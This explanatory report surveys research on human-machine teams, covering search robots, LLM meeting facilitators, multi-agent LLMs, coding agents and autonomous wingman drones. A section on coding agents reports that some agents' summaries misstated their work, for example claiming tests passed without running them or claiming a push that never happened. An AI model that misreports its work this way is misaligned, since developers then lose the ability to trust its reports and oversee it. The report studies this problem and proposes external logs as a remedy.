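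For example, suppose a robot treats a new operator as if she had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones, an accuracy of 80%. From its sensor data, it estimates a 90% chance that a vehicle is a truck and a 10% chance that it is a car. She says "car". Her answer is four times as likely for a car as for a truck, so the odds of a truck fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 4, or 69%. Because she is probably but not certainly wrong, the robot lowers its estimate of her accuracy only from 80% to 76%. If somebody later confirms that the vehicle was a truck, the estimate drops to 73%.

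With many target types and several reports on each, this calculation has no closed-form solution, so Muesing's program approximates it by random sampling. It draws a plausible target type given the current estimate of the operator's error rates, then draws plausible error rates given that type, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the draws shows the uncertainty in both.

A person's successive reports also aren't independent, since someone who has just said "truck" is likely to say it again. Muesing therefore lets the probability of each report depend on the one before. With five target types, this would take 500 probabilities per operator, which nobody could estimate from a few hours of work. He cuts them to 16 by recording only whether each report named or ruled out a type and whether it was correct. As a result, the program can no longer learn that an operator confuses two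 particular types.

Muesing tested this only with simulated operators. *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023) describes a faster method for people who circle the target's location on a screen. The method also tracks changes in their reliability, but it too was tested only in simulation. Machlev and Sarne (2020), in *Predicting Crowdworkers’ Performance as Human-Sensors for Robot Navigation*, address the same problem for online workers who describe surroundings to a robot's route planner.

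This kind of learning can go wrong when no one supplies the right answers. A robot with a faulty camera could lower its estimate of an operator's accuracy because she keeps correcting it. It would then assign less value to asking her, and so consult her less when it most needed her help. Occasional targets whose identity is known from another source would help keep the estimate accurate.

### Giving people more or less weight

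A person's reliability can also change within a shift. The US Army Research Laboratory's privileged sensing framework is a general scheme for dealing with this. R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017) presents it in the laboratory's own words. The framework treats the person as "a special class of sensor" and weights each partner's information according to the task, the situation and that partner's strengths. Amar Marathe, one of the researchers, argued that earlier systems used people as a failsafe but did not account for how much fatigue and shifts of attention affect them.

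In the two-room example, suppose the person says "kitchen". If she is alert and right 80% of the time, the chance that the kitchen is the right room rises from 40% to 73%, and the robot should go there. If she is tired and right only 60% of the time, the chance rises to just 50%. The robot would therefore be justified in responding differently to the same answer from her at the start of a shift than at the end.

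To do so, the robot must be able to tell that she is tired. The framework relies on advances in monitoring technology, but if a monitor mistook concentration for drowsiness, the robot would discount reliable evidence. The laboratory says that joint performance was significantly better in simulation experiments, but the announcement gives no figures.

#### Taking the more confident answer

A simpler way to weight the partners' answers is to ask both how sure they are and use the more confident one's answer. Psychologists call this maximum confidence slating and have found that it can make pairs of people more accurate than either person alone. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, tried it with people who remotely drove two simulated robots through a doorway and judged which responded with less delay.

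Each participant made 100 such judgments and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw an aid's answer and confidence rating, and could change their mind. The aid was right 70% of the time throughout. For some participants, its confidence was well calibrated, meaning here that it was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For others, its confidence was hardly related to whether its answer was right. The researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 80, after excluding those who performed poorly or gave almost the same confidence rating every time.

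When person and aid disagreed, the confidence rule was right more often than the participants' own final choices. The rule was 74.95% accurate with the well-calibrated aid and 70.47% accurate with the poorly calibrated one, even though both aids were right equally often. The poorly calibrated aid also did more harm when people made the final choice, with switches from a right answer to a wrong one making up 25.58% of changes, compared with 10.95% for the well-calibrated one. It is unclear what counted as a change, because with only two robots to choose from, right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right switches should add up to 100%, and they don't.

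Nguyen and colleagues also report that with the poorly calibrated aid, the better partner alone slightly outperformed the rule. If so, a partner with misplaced confidence can make a team worse than its best member. But the comparison paired people with the aid afterward, on a computer, and the paper claims strong significance for a test statistic of −1.15, which would normally mean a difference well within chance.

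The researchers acknowledge that the aid and the participants also had the same information. The rule is less suitable when partners have different information, because it discards everything the less confident partner knows. Suppose a target is initially equally likely to be in any of three rooms, and the robot and the person have independent evidence about where it is.

| | Library | Study | Kitchen |
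|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's estimate | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Person's estimate | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Combined | 11% | 77% | 12% |

The person is more confident than the robot, so under the rule, the robot goes to the kitchen. The best room by far is the study, although neither partner would have picked it. To find this out, they would have to share more than their favourite answers and confidence ratings.

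### When people repeat what the robot told them

The table's last row depends on the two estimates being independent. Designers of search robots usually make the same assumption, which *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering* (2015) and the drone study both state explicitly. But in both of Burks's trials, the observers could see the robot's current estimate on their screens while they answered its questions, so their answers may not have been independent of it.

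An observer can then make the same mistake as the pilot who confirmed a hostile symbol because the software had drawn it. If she says "library" only because the screen shows it as the likelier answer, a robot that treats her answers as 80% reliable raises its estimate from 60% to 86% without any new evidence.

Muesing warns that dependent reports lead to double counting, and his model accounts for an operator who repeats herself. But in its equations, each report depends only on the true target and her previous report, so if she copies the probabilities on the display, her report still counts as independent evidence.

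The robot could hide its estimate until its human partner has answered, but then she couldn't see its mistakes, which often prompt useful corrections. If the robot instead asked whether she saw the target herself, it could leave its estimate on the screen and give her answer less weight when she was guessing.

### Tiredness, false reports and frustration

People can answer only so many questions. *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search* refers to an experiment in which people worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 simulated robots and reached the limits of what they could handle. If each of 12 robots asks one question a minute, their operator gets one every five seconds. The value-of-information rule can account for this through its penalty for asking, but the designer has to set that penalty. In the drone study it was always one point, whether the observer was idle or busy answering something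 else.

Reported workload differed little across the three modes in that study, though 20 of the 36 participants gave their highest workload rating to the mode with both channels. Participants reported more trust in the drone in that mode than when it never asked questions, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. One wrote that having the drone ask questions and respond to the answers "built trust".

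Misreports are harder to deal with because some are deliberate. Burks and colleagues assume an "imperfect but well-intentioned" person who passes on false information only by mistake. In the drone trial, however, one well-intentioned participant knowingly gave a false location to draw the drone away from a town it kept searching. The system accepted only evidence from him, so he disguised an order as evidence. Burks and colleagues point out that a truthful "not in the town" would have worked equally well. A robot that learned from his reports might have judged him unreliable and ignored his next real sighting. Letting people give orders openly would remove much of the temptation to misreport.

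Other participants were frustrated because the drone seemed to ignore them. It sometimes flew to cut off an escape route instead of going where they had seen the target, and some were surprised when it then caught the target. They could not tell whether the drone had discounted their report or used it to plan an interception. A short explanation might have settled that, as it might have for the analysts whose autopilot rejected their waypoints.

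### Who has the last word

A robot that gives less weight to a tired operator's input may seem to threaten human authority. Muesing argues for keeping people involved in military surveillance because algorithms don't perform perfectly in every situation and decisions there ultimately pass through a human chain of command. Ahmed, in University of Colorado Boulder's *Nisar Ahmed*, likewise says that nobody can fully remove the human, because drones still serve people. A person may also know something the robot has no words for, such as that the man in the kitchen is a plumber.

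One reply is that doubting a report differs from disobeying an order. A ship's captain can weigh a lookout's report without confusing either of them about who is in command. A robot could give little weight to "I think he's in the kitchen" and still obey "Search the kitchen now". The Army's researchers seem to want something similar. They describe the person as the central authority but deny that she should be the "absolute command arbiter", and they want machines to catch human decisions that would end in disaster. Those aims conflict whenever she insists on a decision that the machine judges disastrous.

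Another reply is that giving a person the final decision doesn't guarantee the best answer. Nguyen's participants did worse when they made the final choice than the confidence rule did. But they were making small, repeatable judgments with correct answers that the experimenters knew, so the result provides little evidence about whether software should overrule someone who is deciding whether to fire a missile.

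A person's final authority is also worth less if she decides using information in which the robot has already discounted her evidence. She may see a map that gives the kitchen a 50% chance and not know that the robot gave her own sighting almost no weight. A robot that weighs people's reports should therefore probably show them the weights it used, so that they can object before they decide.

These robots could ask people where a target was, and some could estimate how reliable the answers were, which helped the drone catch far more targets than it did alone. But they did not ask how the person knew, when she had seen the target, or whether she was only repeating the robot's own estimate. The observers could see that estimate but could not ask what it was based on.

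## Language models in teams where each member holds different facts

With a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies, the people who helped the search robots could have typed "Why do you think he's in the library?" and then asked how old the sighting was. They would not have needed a fixed vocabulary or the model sentences that the software pilot in Cooke's trials depended on.

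When someone asks a language model where a figure came from, the model generates a plausible reply, which may not match what it did. A radar system, by contrast, retrieves stored measurements when an operator opens a track's history. If the model took a fuel figure from last month's file, it might still write "from this morning's maintenance record", because that is what people usually write. Asking again doesn't verify the answer, because the second reply comes from the same model. A team that works with such an agent therefore needs to know whether the agent helps bring out facts held by different members, and also whether it describes its own work accurately.

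### Working out who knows what

An agent needs some idea of who holds a private fact to draw it out. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, built an agent that infers this from a team's messages. They used recorded chats from an experiment in which 145 people, in 29 teams of five, investigated an art theft with five suspects. Each person had one clue that everyone shared and one that nobody else had, and could message only certain teammates.

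The agent, which was not a language model, applied Bayes' rule to messages that the researchers had coded by hand, for example as "definitely not suspect 4" or "maybe suspect 4". Each person had their own agent, which had access only to the messages that person sent and received. It kept separate estimates of what that person and each teammate believed, and combined them into an answer.

Given the same clues and messages, people named the right culprit 66.2% of the time and the agent 77.2%. The researchers tuned the agent on these same teams, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new ones. People did worse with more teammates to talk to, although each teammate could supply a new clue, while the agent did best with the most teammates.

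Westby and Riedl then let the agent pass on messages. It looked for teammates whose apparent beliefs differed from its own and chose the message that should bring their beliefs closest to its own. This raised accuracy to 82.1%, compared with 79.0% for passing on a random message. But the test was a simulation in which other agents received the messages, and a busy person might have ignored them.

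The agent also had no way to ask what information a message was based on. In one chat, a participant asked a teammate, "Did you get a no Thursday info?", and two people replied that they had. Since each private clue went to only one person, this was probably the clue that everybody had. The agent's formula multiplies its estimates of different teammates' beliefs as if they were independent, so it could count a shared clue several times. Such overcounting probably did little harm in a puzzle with reliable clues, but it would matter if the repeated clue were a faulty radar report.

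### Two facilitators with different results

Other researchers have put language models into live discussions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose one of three invented cities to host a sports event. Each of the ten facts about a city counted as one point if good and minus one if bad. On all ten facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member's sheet showed only some of the facts, and on every sheet Myloria led with 3 points and no other city had more than 2.

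Some groups had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, and some had a sixth participant as facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which received none of the facts in advance. It posted a message every 90 seconds and had instructions to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of pros and cons.

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help. All five members contributed something new in 61% of the aided groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But only 23% of the aided groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups. This difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from these percentages puts the model's true effect between 23 percentage points worse and 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

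Besides missing some facts, the groups made poor use of the ones their members mentioned. If each group with the model had added up the points for those facts, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Instead, the groups' choices depended more on what members mentioned about Myloria than on what they mentioned about Eldoron. Alsobay and colleagues suspect that people kept interpreting new facts in light of their early preference. The model's messages may also have hindered the groups. They averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators' messages, and some participants felt rushed.

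Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had a much better result with 138 groups of three in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Each group chose among three candidates for a professorship, each with ten ratings for things such as teaching and funding. All three members knew four of the ratings, and each member alone knew two more. The facilitator, GPT-5, could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a rival candidate. After each new message, the system scored how helpful each of these steps would be and took one only if its score was high enough. Some groups shared a facilitator, and in others each member had a private one.

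Of the 46 groups without a facilitator, 15 (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate. With a facilitator, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it was shared or private.

The shared facilitator saw no candidate's ratings until somebody mentioned them in the chat, but its instructions listed which member held the ratings for teaching, which for funding, and so on. Westby and Riedl's agent, by contrast, had to infer who knew what. Each private facilitator's instructions covered only its own user.

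#### Why one helped and the other didn't

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' first leanings | All towards the same wrong city | Each towards a different candidate, one of them the best |
| How to recognise the best option | Groups weighed the facts themselves | Most "exceptional" ratings, a rule stated in advance |
| Facilitator | GPT-4o, every 90 seconds | GPT-5, when a message seemed helpful |
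| Challenge to an early consensus | Not part of its instructions | One of its three possible steps |
| What counted as success | A majority reported the best city as the group's choice | All three members voted for the best candidate |
| Success without and with the model | 31% and 23% | 32.6% and 56.5% |

Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Members' initial preferences probably mattered a lot. In Córdova's groups, one member already favoured the best candidate and had to persuade two people who disagreed with each other, whereas nobody in Alsobay's groups began by arguing for Eldoron. The stated rule must have helped too, since members who had pooled their ratings could count them. Weighing friendly residents against high humidity takes judgement, which lets an early preference influence the result more.

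The definition of success also favoured Córdova's facilitator. A group in which two of three members voted for the best candidate counted as a failure, so a facilitator could raise the success rate just by getting people to agree. Groups with a facilitator sent almost 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Information sharing increased less. Of the six private ratings for the best candidate, unaided groups mentioned 1.7 on average, groups with private facilitators 1.9 and groups with a shared one 2.3.

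Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group had seen enough by the end to identify the best candidate. All three members had seen enough in 15 unaided groups, 12 groups with private facilitators and 19 groups with a shared facilitator. If the groups with a shared facilitator had used their information to vote correctly at the same rates as unaided groups, about 17 would have succeeded instead of 26. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the groups used what they had heard, or from a greater readiness to agree. In 11 of the facilitated groups, nobody had seen enough to identify the best candidate, yet six of them voted for that candidate unanimously, compared with one of eight such unaided groups. Better reasoning can hardly explain this difference, though the numbers are small.

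Participants preferred the shared facilitator. Some of those with a private facilitator disliked not seeing its messages to their teammates, and private advice does add to the facts that only one member holds.

Teams identifying an aircraft may resemble either experiment. If one operator thinks an approaching aircraft is an airliner and another thinks it is a fighter, a facilitator that gets them to compare evidence could help a good deal. The crew of USS Vincennes, who had largely decided that the aircraft was an F-14, were more like Alsobay's groups, and drawing out a few more facts might not have changed their minds.

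### When all the members are language models

A person may also receive an answer that several agents have already agreed on. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested groups made up only of language models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose whether people should shelter on a hill, in a town or in a city. All four know that people can reach the city by a bridge. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents must combine these two facts to rule out the bridge.

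Across 15 models, groups whose members held different facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single model that had all the facts. The models could use a fact once another had stated it, but they did not consider what the others might know, and they settled too early on the option favoured by the facts they all held. Larger groups did worse. Giving the exchange a simple structure improved results substantially, as it does with people.

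For three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested groups of people.

| Correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts, but discussion closed less of the gap between the first and last columns for GPT-4.1 (31%) than for people (54%).

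These results may overstate the problem for a well-designed system. The researchers did not tell the agents that others might have different facts, whereas the students in the 1985 experiment knew this. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, also have successors. However, different prompts did not remove the failure. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a method for controlling communication between models with private clues, still starts from the observation that more agents or more rounds of discussion don't guarantee better reasoning.

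If four agents agree on the bridge but all relied on the facts they had in common, their agreement should count as one opinion, though a reader might take it as four. The agent that had the warning about the dam still hasn't mentioned it.

### A database on one side, preferences on the other

Many people working alone use a language model for decisions where the model can search more data than they could read, while they know what they want. *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) presents three tasks of this kind: assigning reviewers to conference papers, planning a route through a city, and arranging travel for a group of friends. Each task is scored on the quality of the final decision.

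This is easier than a hidden profile in one way, because both partners know that the other has something they lack. They still may not know which fact is worth mentioning. Suppose the agent has the opening hours of every museum in a city, and only the user knows that her father can't climb stairs. The agent could plan a day in which every time and price is right but her father can't enter two of the buildings. To avoid this, the agent has to ask about her companions, or she has to guess that its database includes lifts and mention her father. Lin and colleagues list goal-directed behaviour among the difficulties for models, and here that would include asking the questions that a decision depends on.

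The τ-bench benchmark divides knowledge in a similar way, between a customer who has a request and an agent that has the company's records. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on it, five times per task. Models often failed when repeating a task they had already solved. Some also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The result can therefore depend on how a person phrases a request.

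In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a human leader questions AI team members who each hold some of the clues, divides the available time between the options and makes the decision. The researchers know which clues each agent received, so they can check its answers against them. An agent that has spent an hour searching and editing files is harder to check, because its partner did not see what it found.

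### What agents report about their own work

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied this problem in 5,851 sessions of developers using an agent to work on their code. A coding agent acts through tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, and the surrounding software logs each call. When the agent finishes, it writes a summary for the developer. A researcher can check the summary against the log because the agent doesn't write the log.

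To measure how much the summaries left out, the researchers had a language model split each one into claims. Fixed rules matched a claim to an action if the claim named the relevant file or command, and another model call judged most of the rest. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions in the log.

The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. They gave a model only the summary and asked it to list the kinds of action that it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They then compared this list with the log:

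$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{matching actions}}{\text{actions listed} + \text{actions logged}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average was 0.20, which the paper describes as recovering about a fifth of the log.

Both figures largely reflect how short the summaries were. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, even a perfectly accurate summary can refer to at most 4 of the 59, or 7%. A reader who correctly lists those four actions and nothing else scores 8/63, or 0.13. The typical session scored 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a summary has to be shorter than the log. Few developers would want one that mentioned every file the agent had opened.

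A human coder checked 99 claims that the fixed rules could not match and found support in the log for only 36. In one session, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported sending its changes to a remote server, but the log contained no such command. This proportion doesn't apply to all claims, because the sample left out those that were easiest to confirm. An unsupported claim may also be true, since the tests might have passed if the agent had run them.

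The model that judged the same 99 claims accepted 66 of them, including 37 of the 63 that the human coder had rejected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were supported. A stronger model might do better, but this result is a reason not to rely on a second model to check the first.

The summaries also tended to drift towards the agent's plan. In sessions where agents had stated a plan, they left an average of 28% of its steps undone. The more the actions departed from the plan, the more the summary resembled the plan instead of the log, with a correlation of 0.55. The comparison covers only the order of six broad kinds of action, so it can't show that a summary misreported a particular step. But like the switch positions in the Tornado's cockpit, a summary that follows the plan shows only what was intended, and a developer most needs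 an accurate account when the agent has done something else.

### Stated confidence and cited sources

Someone who can't check every claim might ask the agent how sure it is. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents this after each task and measured their calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds in 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it states higher confidence for its successes than for its failures.

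An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. Suppose it succeeds in 80 of 100 tasks and states 80% confidence every time. Its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help anyone find the 20 failures. Another agent also succeeds in 80 of 100 tasks, but it states 95% confidence on 80 tasks, of which 76 succeed, and 20% on the other 20, of which four succeed. It is just as well calibrated, and a user who checks only the 20 low-confidence tasks will find 16 of the 20 failures.

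The study covers models released up to mid-2026, and calibration had improved noticeably in the recent ones. Discrimination had also generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, a set of tasks that require web search, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Some of the newest models discriminated less well on GAIA than earlier ones. In such tasks an agent gathers facts its partner hasn't seen, so its confidence is least helpful where the partner can't easily judge for herself.

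A cited source may not support the claim, even though it seems firmer than a confidence figure because the reader can open it. In the case of the untested code, the agent could have added a working link to its search of the test files, but the link would not have shown that the tests passed. Several citations may also repeat a single report, as when an agent cites two news sites that reprinted the same press release. Nor can the reader tell from a citation alone whether the agent read the page before writing the claim or added the citation afterwards to support it.

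### Answers that come from a record

The most basic remedy is a log, kept outside the model, of what the agent did and when. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier work by Chan and colleagues, who called for such logs because nobody can assume that an agent describes itself reliably. But logs are long, and in three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also review, people found raw records of an agent's actions cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

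Links between claims and log entries reduce the searching. Some systems create the link when the agent writes the claim, which is safer than having the agent look for support afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an action, such as "I edited the file", to the action itself, and a claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", to the test that confirmed it. If there was no such test, the display should mark the claim. About a third of the claims in their study were about results.

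Software could also answer questions from the log instead of letting the model answer from memory. If a developer asks "Did you run the tests?", the software could search the log for a test command and show the entry with its time, or report that there is none. A language model could still interpret the question and word the reply, as long as the developer also sees the entry.

| Remedy | What a person can check | What can still go wrong |
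|---|---|---|
| Log outside the model | What the agent did, in what order and when | Nobody reads it, or readers miss the important entry |
| Links from claims to entries | What a particular claim rests on | The entry exists but doesn't support the claim |
| Questions answered from the log | One specific point, quickly | The search misses an entry, or the model misstates it |

Answers from the log would probably be best for a partner with little time, since she has to read only one entry. The other two remedies would still help, because a marked claim can alert her to a problem she hadn't thought to ask about. But no log can show where a fact came from if the model learned it in training, or why the agent preferred one plan to another, so the accurate reply to such questions is that there is no record.

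The facilitators asked people for facts, but not where the facts came from, how old they were, whether they were independent or how reliable they were. The extra facts improved decisions in only one of the two experiments. Developers could ask a coding agent all four questions in ordinary language, but they needed the log to confirm where its information came from and how old it was. The agent's stated confidence was some guide to its reliability, though a poor one on open-ended searches.

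## Autonomous wingmen and aviation rules on what a system must tell its crew

A developer can open a coding agent's log whenever she has time, but a fighter pilot may have only seconds to check what an escort drone has reported, and any log is on another aircraft, accessed over a radio link. The US Air Force is already flying teams of pilots and drones. The US Defense Department and Europe's civil aviation regulator have each set out what an automated system should tell the people who work with it.

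### What the aircraft exchange

The Air Force's wingmen, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, are jet drones that fly with crewed fighters. Stassis (2026) reports in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* that the service wants 500 of them ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all. The two designs furthest along are Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. An older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, has stood in for them in many tests.

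An F-35 fighter carries a radar, infrared cameras that cover every direction, and receivers that pick up other radars. SlashGear's *What Is A Wingman Drone* noted in mid-2025 that little information was available about the sensors the two new drone designs might carry, so outsiders can't tell how much a drone's evidence will overlap with that of the pilot it flies with. A drone with an infrared camera would add more to an F-22's radar picture than a drone with a similar radar would.

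In a 2026 demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base in California, an MQ-20 drone flew for three and a half hours under the command of an F-35 pilot whose aircraft stayed on the ground. The pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to move waypoints and order manoeuvres, and the drone's software worked out how to fly them. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming with MQ-20 Avenger*, the drone also sent tracks back to the fighter, including data from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own position and identity.

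The drone and the fighter may both receive the same airliner's broadcast, so the pilot could count one transmission twice. Neither Military & Aerospace Electronics' nor Airforce Technology's coverage of the test mentions a label that would let the pilot distinguish a track based on that broadcast from one based on the drone's own sensors.

In other tests, the person giving the orders was in the air. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes the earliest test in the table below, and SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* compares the next two.

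| Test | How the person gave orders | What the drones or stand-ins did |
|---|---|---|
| L-39 jet with two L-29 jets, 2024 | Assigned targets on a touchscreen | Fought two mock enemies with simulated weapons |
| F-22 with MQ-20, October 2025 | Tablet in the cockpit | Flew as the pilot directed |
| F-22 with MQ-20, February 2026 | Interface with software running on the F-22 | Moved waypoints, patrolled, simulated engagements |
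| F-35 on the ground with MQ-20, 2026 | Tablet in the cockpit | Moved waypoints, manoeuvred, sent back tracks |
| F-22 with YFQ-44A, October 2026 | High-level orders in flight | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

These tests show that a pilot can give a drone a broad order over a datalink and that the drone can carry it out, but the makers claim more. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) reports that, after the February flight, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business said the autonomy had used onboard sensors "to make independent decisions". He did not specify the sensors or the decisions in that statement. In New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, a Lockheed Martin executive called the company's cockpit interface "simple and intuitive" but gave no measurements of how pilots coped with it. The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres, simulated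 tasks or autonomy software for the October 2026 flight, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

In all these accounts, the drone receives orders, and in one test it also sends back tracks. None of them describes a pilot or a drone asking for the other's evidence.

### Seconds to ask, over a link that may fail

If two aircraft fly towards each other at 900 kilometres an hour each, the distance between them shrinks by 30 kilometres a minute. It would shrink by about five kilometres in the ten seconds or so that Cooke's crews needed to open a text message.

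The pilot also has her own aircraft to fly. The War Zone reports that Michael Atwood, a vice president at General Atomics, rode in a jet with a control tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft. The F-35 demonstration couldn't test this because its pilot wasn't flying an aircraft.

An enemy will also try to jam the link. The F-35 demonstration used a network of satellites in low orbit, which should be harder to cut off than a single path, but neither account reports an attempt to jam it. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists electronic interference and interrupted communications among the conditions the Air Force still has to test. A failing link is easy to overlook if old data stays on the screen, as it did on USS Gettysburg.

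Limited capacity need not stop the drone from answering the four questions about a track, because the answers are small. Suppose it attaches four bytes to each track. The first identifies which of 256 sources made the observation, and the second gives the observation's age in seconds, up to about four minutes. The third uses one bit for each of eight sensors to show which contributed, which would reveal when two tracks share an input. The fourth gives the source's error rate in present conditions. For 100 tracks, that comes to 400 bytes, while one photograph can take several hundred thousand.

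If the drone sent these bytes with every track, the fighter's own computer could answer the pilot's questions, and her screen could stay uncluttered until she asked. If the link failed, she could still ask about the last tracks received, but the computer would have no data to explain what the drone did afterward.

### When a surprise may be correct

Conventional uncrewed aircraft that lose contact follow a fixed set of approved actions, so a crew can treat anything else as a fault. A test pilot who flew with the new autonomy software in autumn 2025 argues in War on the Rocks that this habit no longer works, because an agent may find a good solution that nobody planned, making its behaviour "both correct and unexpected". Operators who cancel every unexpected action lose much of the agent's usefulness, but accepting them all risks a mid-air collision.

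During the software's first live flight on one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold an altitude and speed inside a marked area and choose which way to turn to stay within it. It unexpectedly made an inappropriate turn, and the test pilot ordered it onto a pre-planned heading.

The test pilot wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for every aircraft that runs the same software. It would classify tasks by their difficulty for the agent, which may differ from their difficulty for a person. For example, an agent trained to support ground troops in a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to supporting troops in an area of another shape. The manual would also state risks as probabilities and account for how much attention the operator can spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for these aircraft, but the test pilot says operators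 still have no guidance on judging whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

A manual could list how reliable an agent is at each task, so the crew could learn this before take-off, when nobody can jam the link. But testers would need about 300 attempts in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails at a task less than once in 100 attempts, and a software update may make those results out of date.

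To judge a particular surprise, the pilot also needs to know what the agent was reacting to. Suppose an agent makes 50 unexpected turns over many patrols. In 30 it is avoiding a real threat, in 12 it is avoiding a false contact on its own radar, and in eight its software has made an error. The agent reports every contact it is trying to avoid, and the pilot then points her own radar at the reported position. Her radar finds 24 of the 30 real threats and, by chance, mistakes clutter for a threat in one of the 12 false cases.

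| What the pilot knows | Correct turns | Mistaken turns | Chance that the turn is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's record | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| The drone reports a contact | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| Her own radar finds it too | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Her own radar finds nothing | 6 | 11 | 35% |

The drone's explanation reveals the eight software errors, because the drone reports no contact in those cases, but it can't reveal the false contacts, since the same radar produced both the turn and the reason for it. Her own radar is useful because its errors are independent of the drone's.

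Even at 35%, she might let the turn continue over empty sea, where a wrong turn would do little harm and cancelling a correct one could lose the drone. With another friendly aircraft close by, she might cancel it even at 71%. The manual could help her weigh those risks in advance, but she can learn which row of the table applies only from the drone's report and her own sensors.

### A cockpit display for a planner's proposals

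*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display designed at the German Aerospace Center for judging whole plans. A planning system proposes what each drone should do, and the pilot chooses one of the proposals or changes one. The researchers worked with fighter pilots to sort all the information that describes a plan into five levels of detail.

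The top level is the mission's expected success rate. The second shows how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and how risky it is. The third breaks the objectives down into tasks, timing and use of resources, and the risk into danger to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and other friendly forces. These three levels stay on the screen, with grey icons for normal values, yellow for moderate problems and red for serious ones. The pilot can click on an icon to open the last two levels, which include flight performance and engine status.

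In one example, eight drones are about to strike an airfield when an anti-aircraft missile system appears near the runway. The success rate of the current plan falls, two icons turn red, and the planner offers plans A and B. The pilot can compare their ratings, see on the map which drone would attack which target under each plan, and check the two timetables side by side.

A pilot could misread the success rate, though. In another example, a plan that meets 60% of its objectives at 80% risk has a success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues call the success rate the sum of the two measures and don't give a formula, but 40 is the average of 60 and 20 (100 minus the risk of 80). If the display calculates it that way, the success rate is a score rather than the chance that the mission succeeds, and a plan certain to meet every objective and lose the drones would show 50%.

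The design is a workable compromise between showing everything and showing only faults that lets a busy pilot start with one colour and ask for more detail. But its layers break a plan down into its parts, and the paper describes no way to trace the missile system's position back to whoever reported it. If the report was an hour old and the launcher has since driven away, the original plan may still be the best one. Pilots can enter a preference for plan A, but that doesn't let them tell the planner that the launcher has gone.

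In tests of earlier displays built on the same principles, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated this display with fighter pilots.

### European guidance for civil aviation

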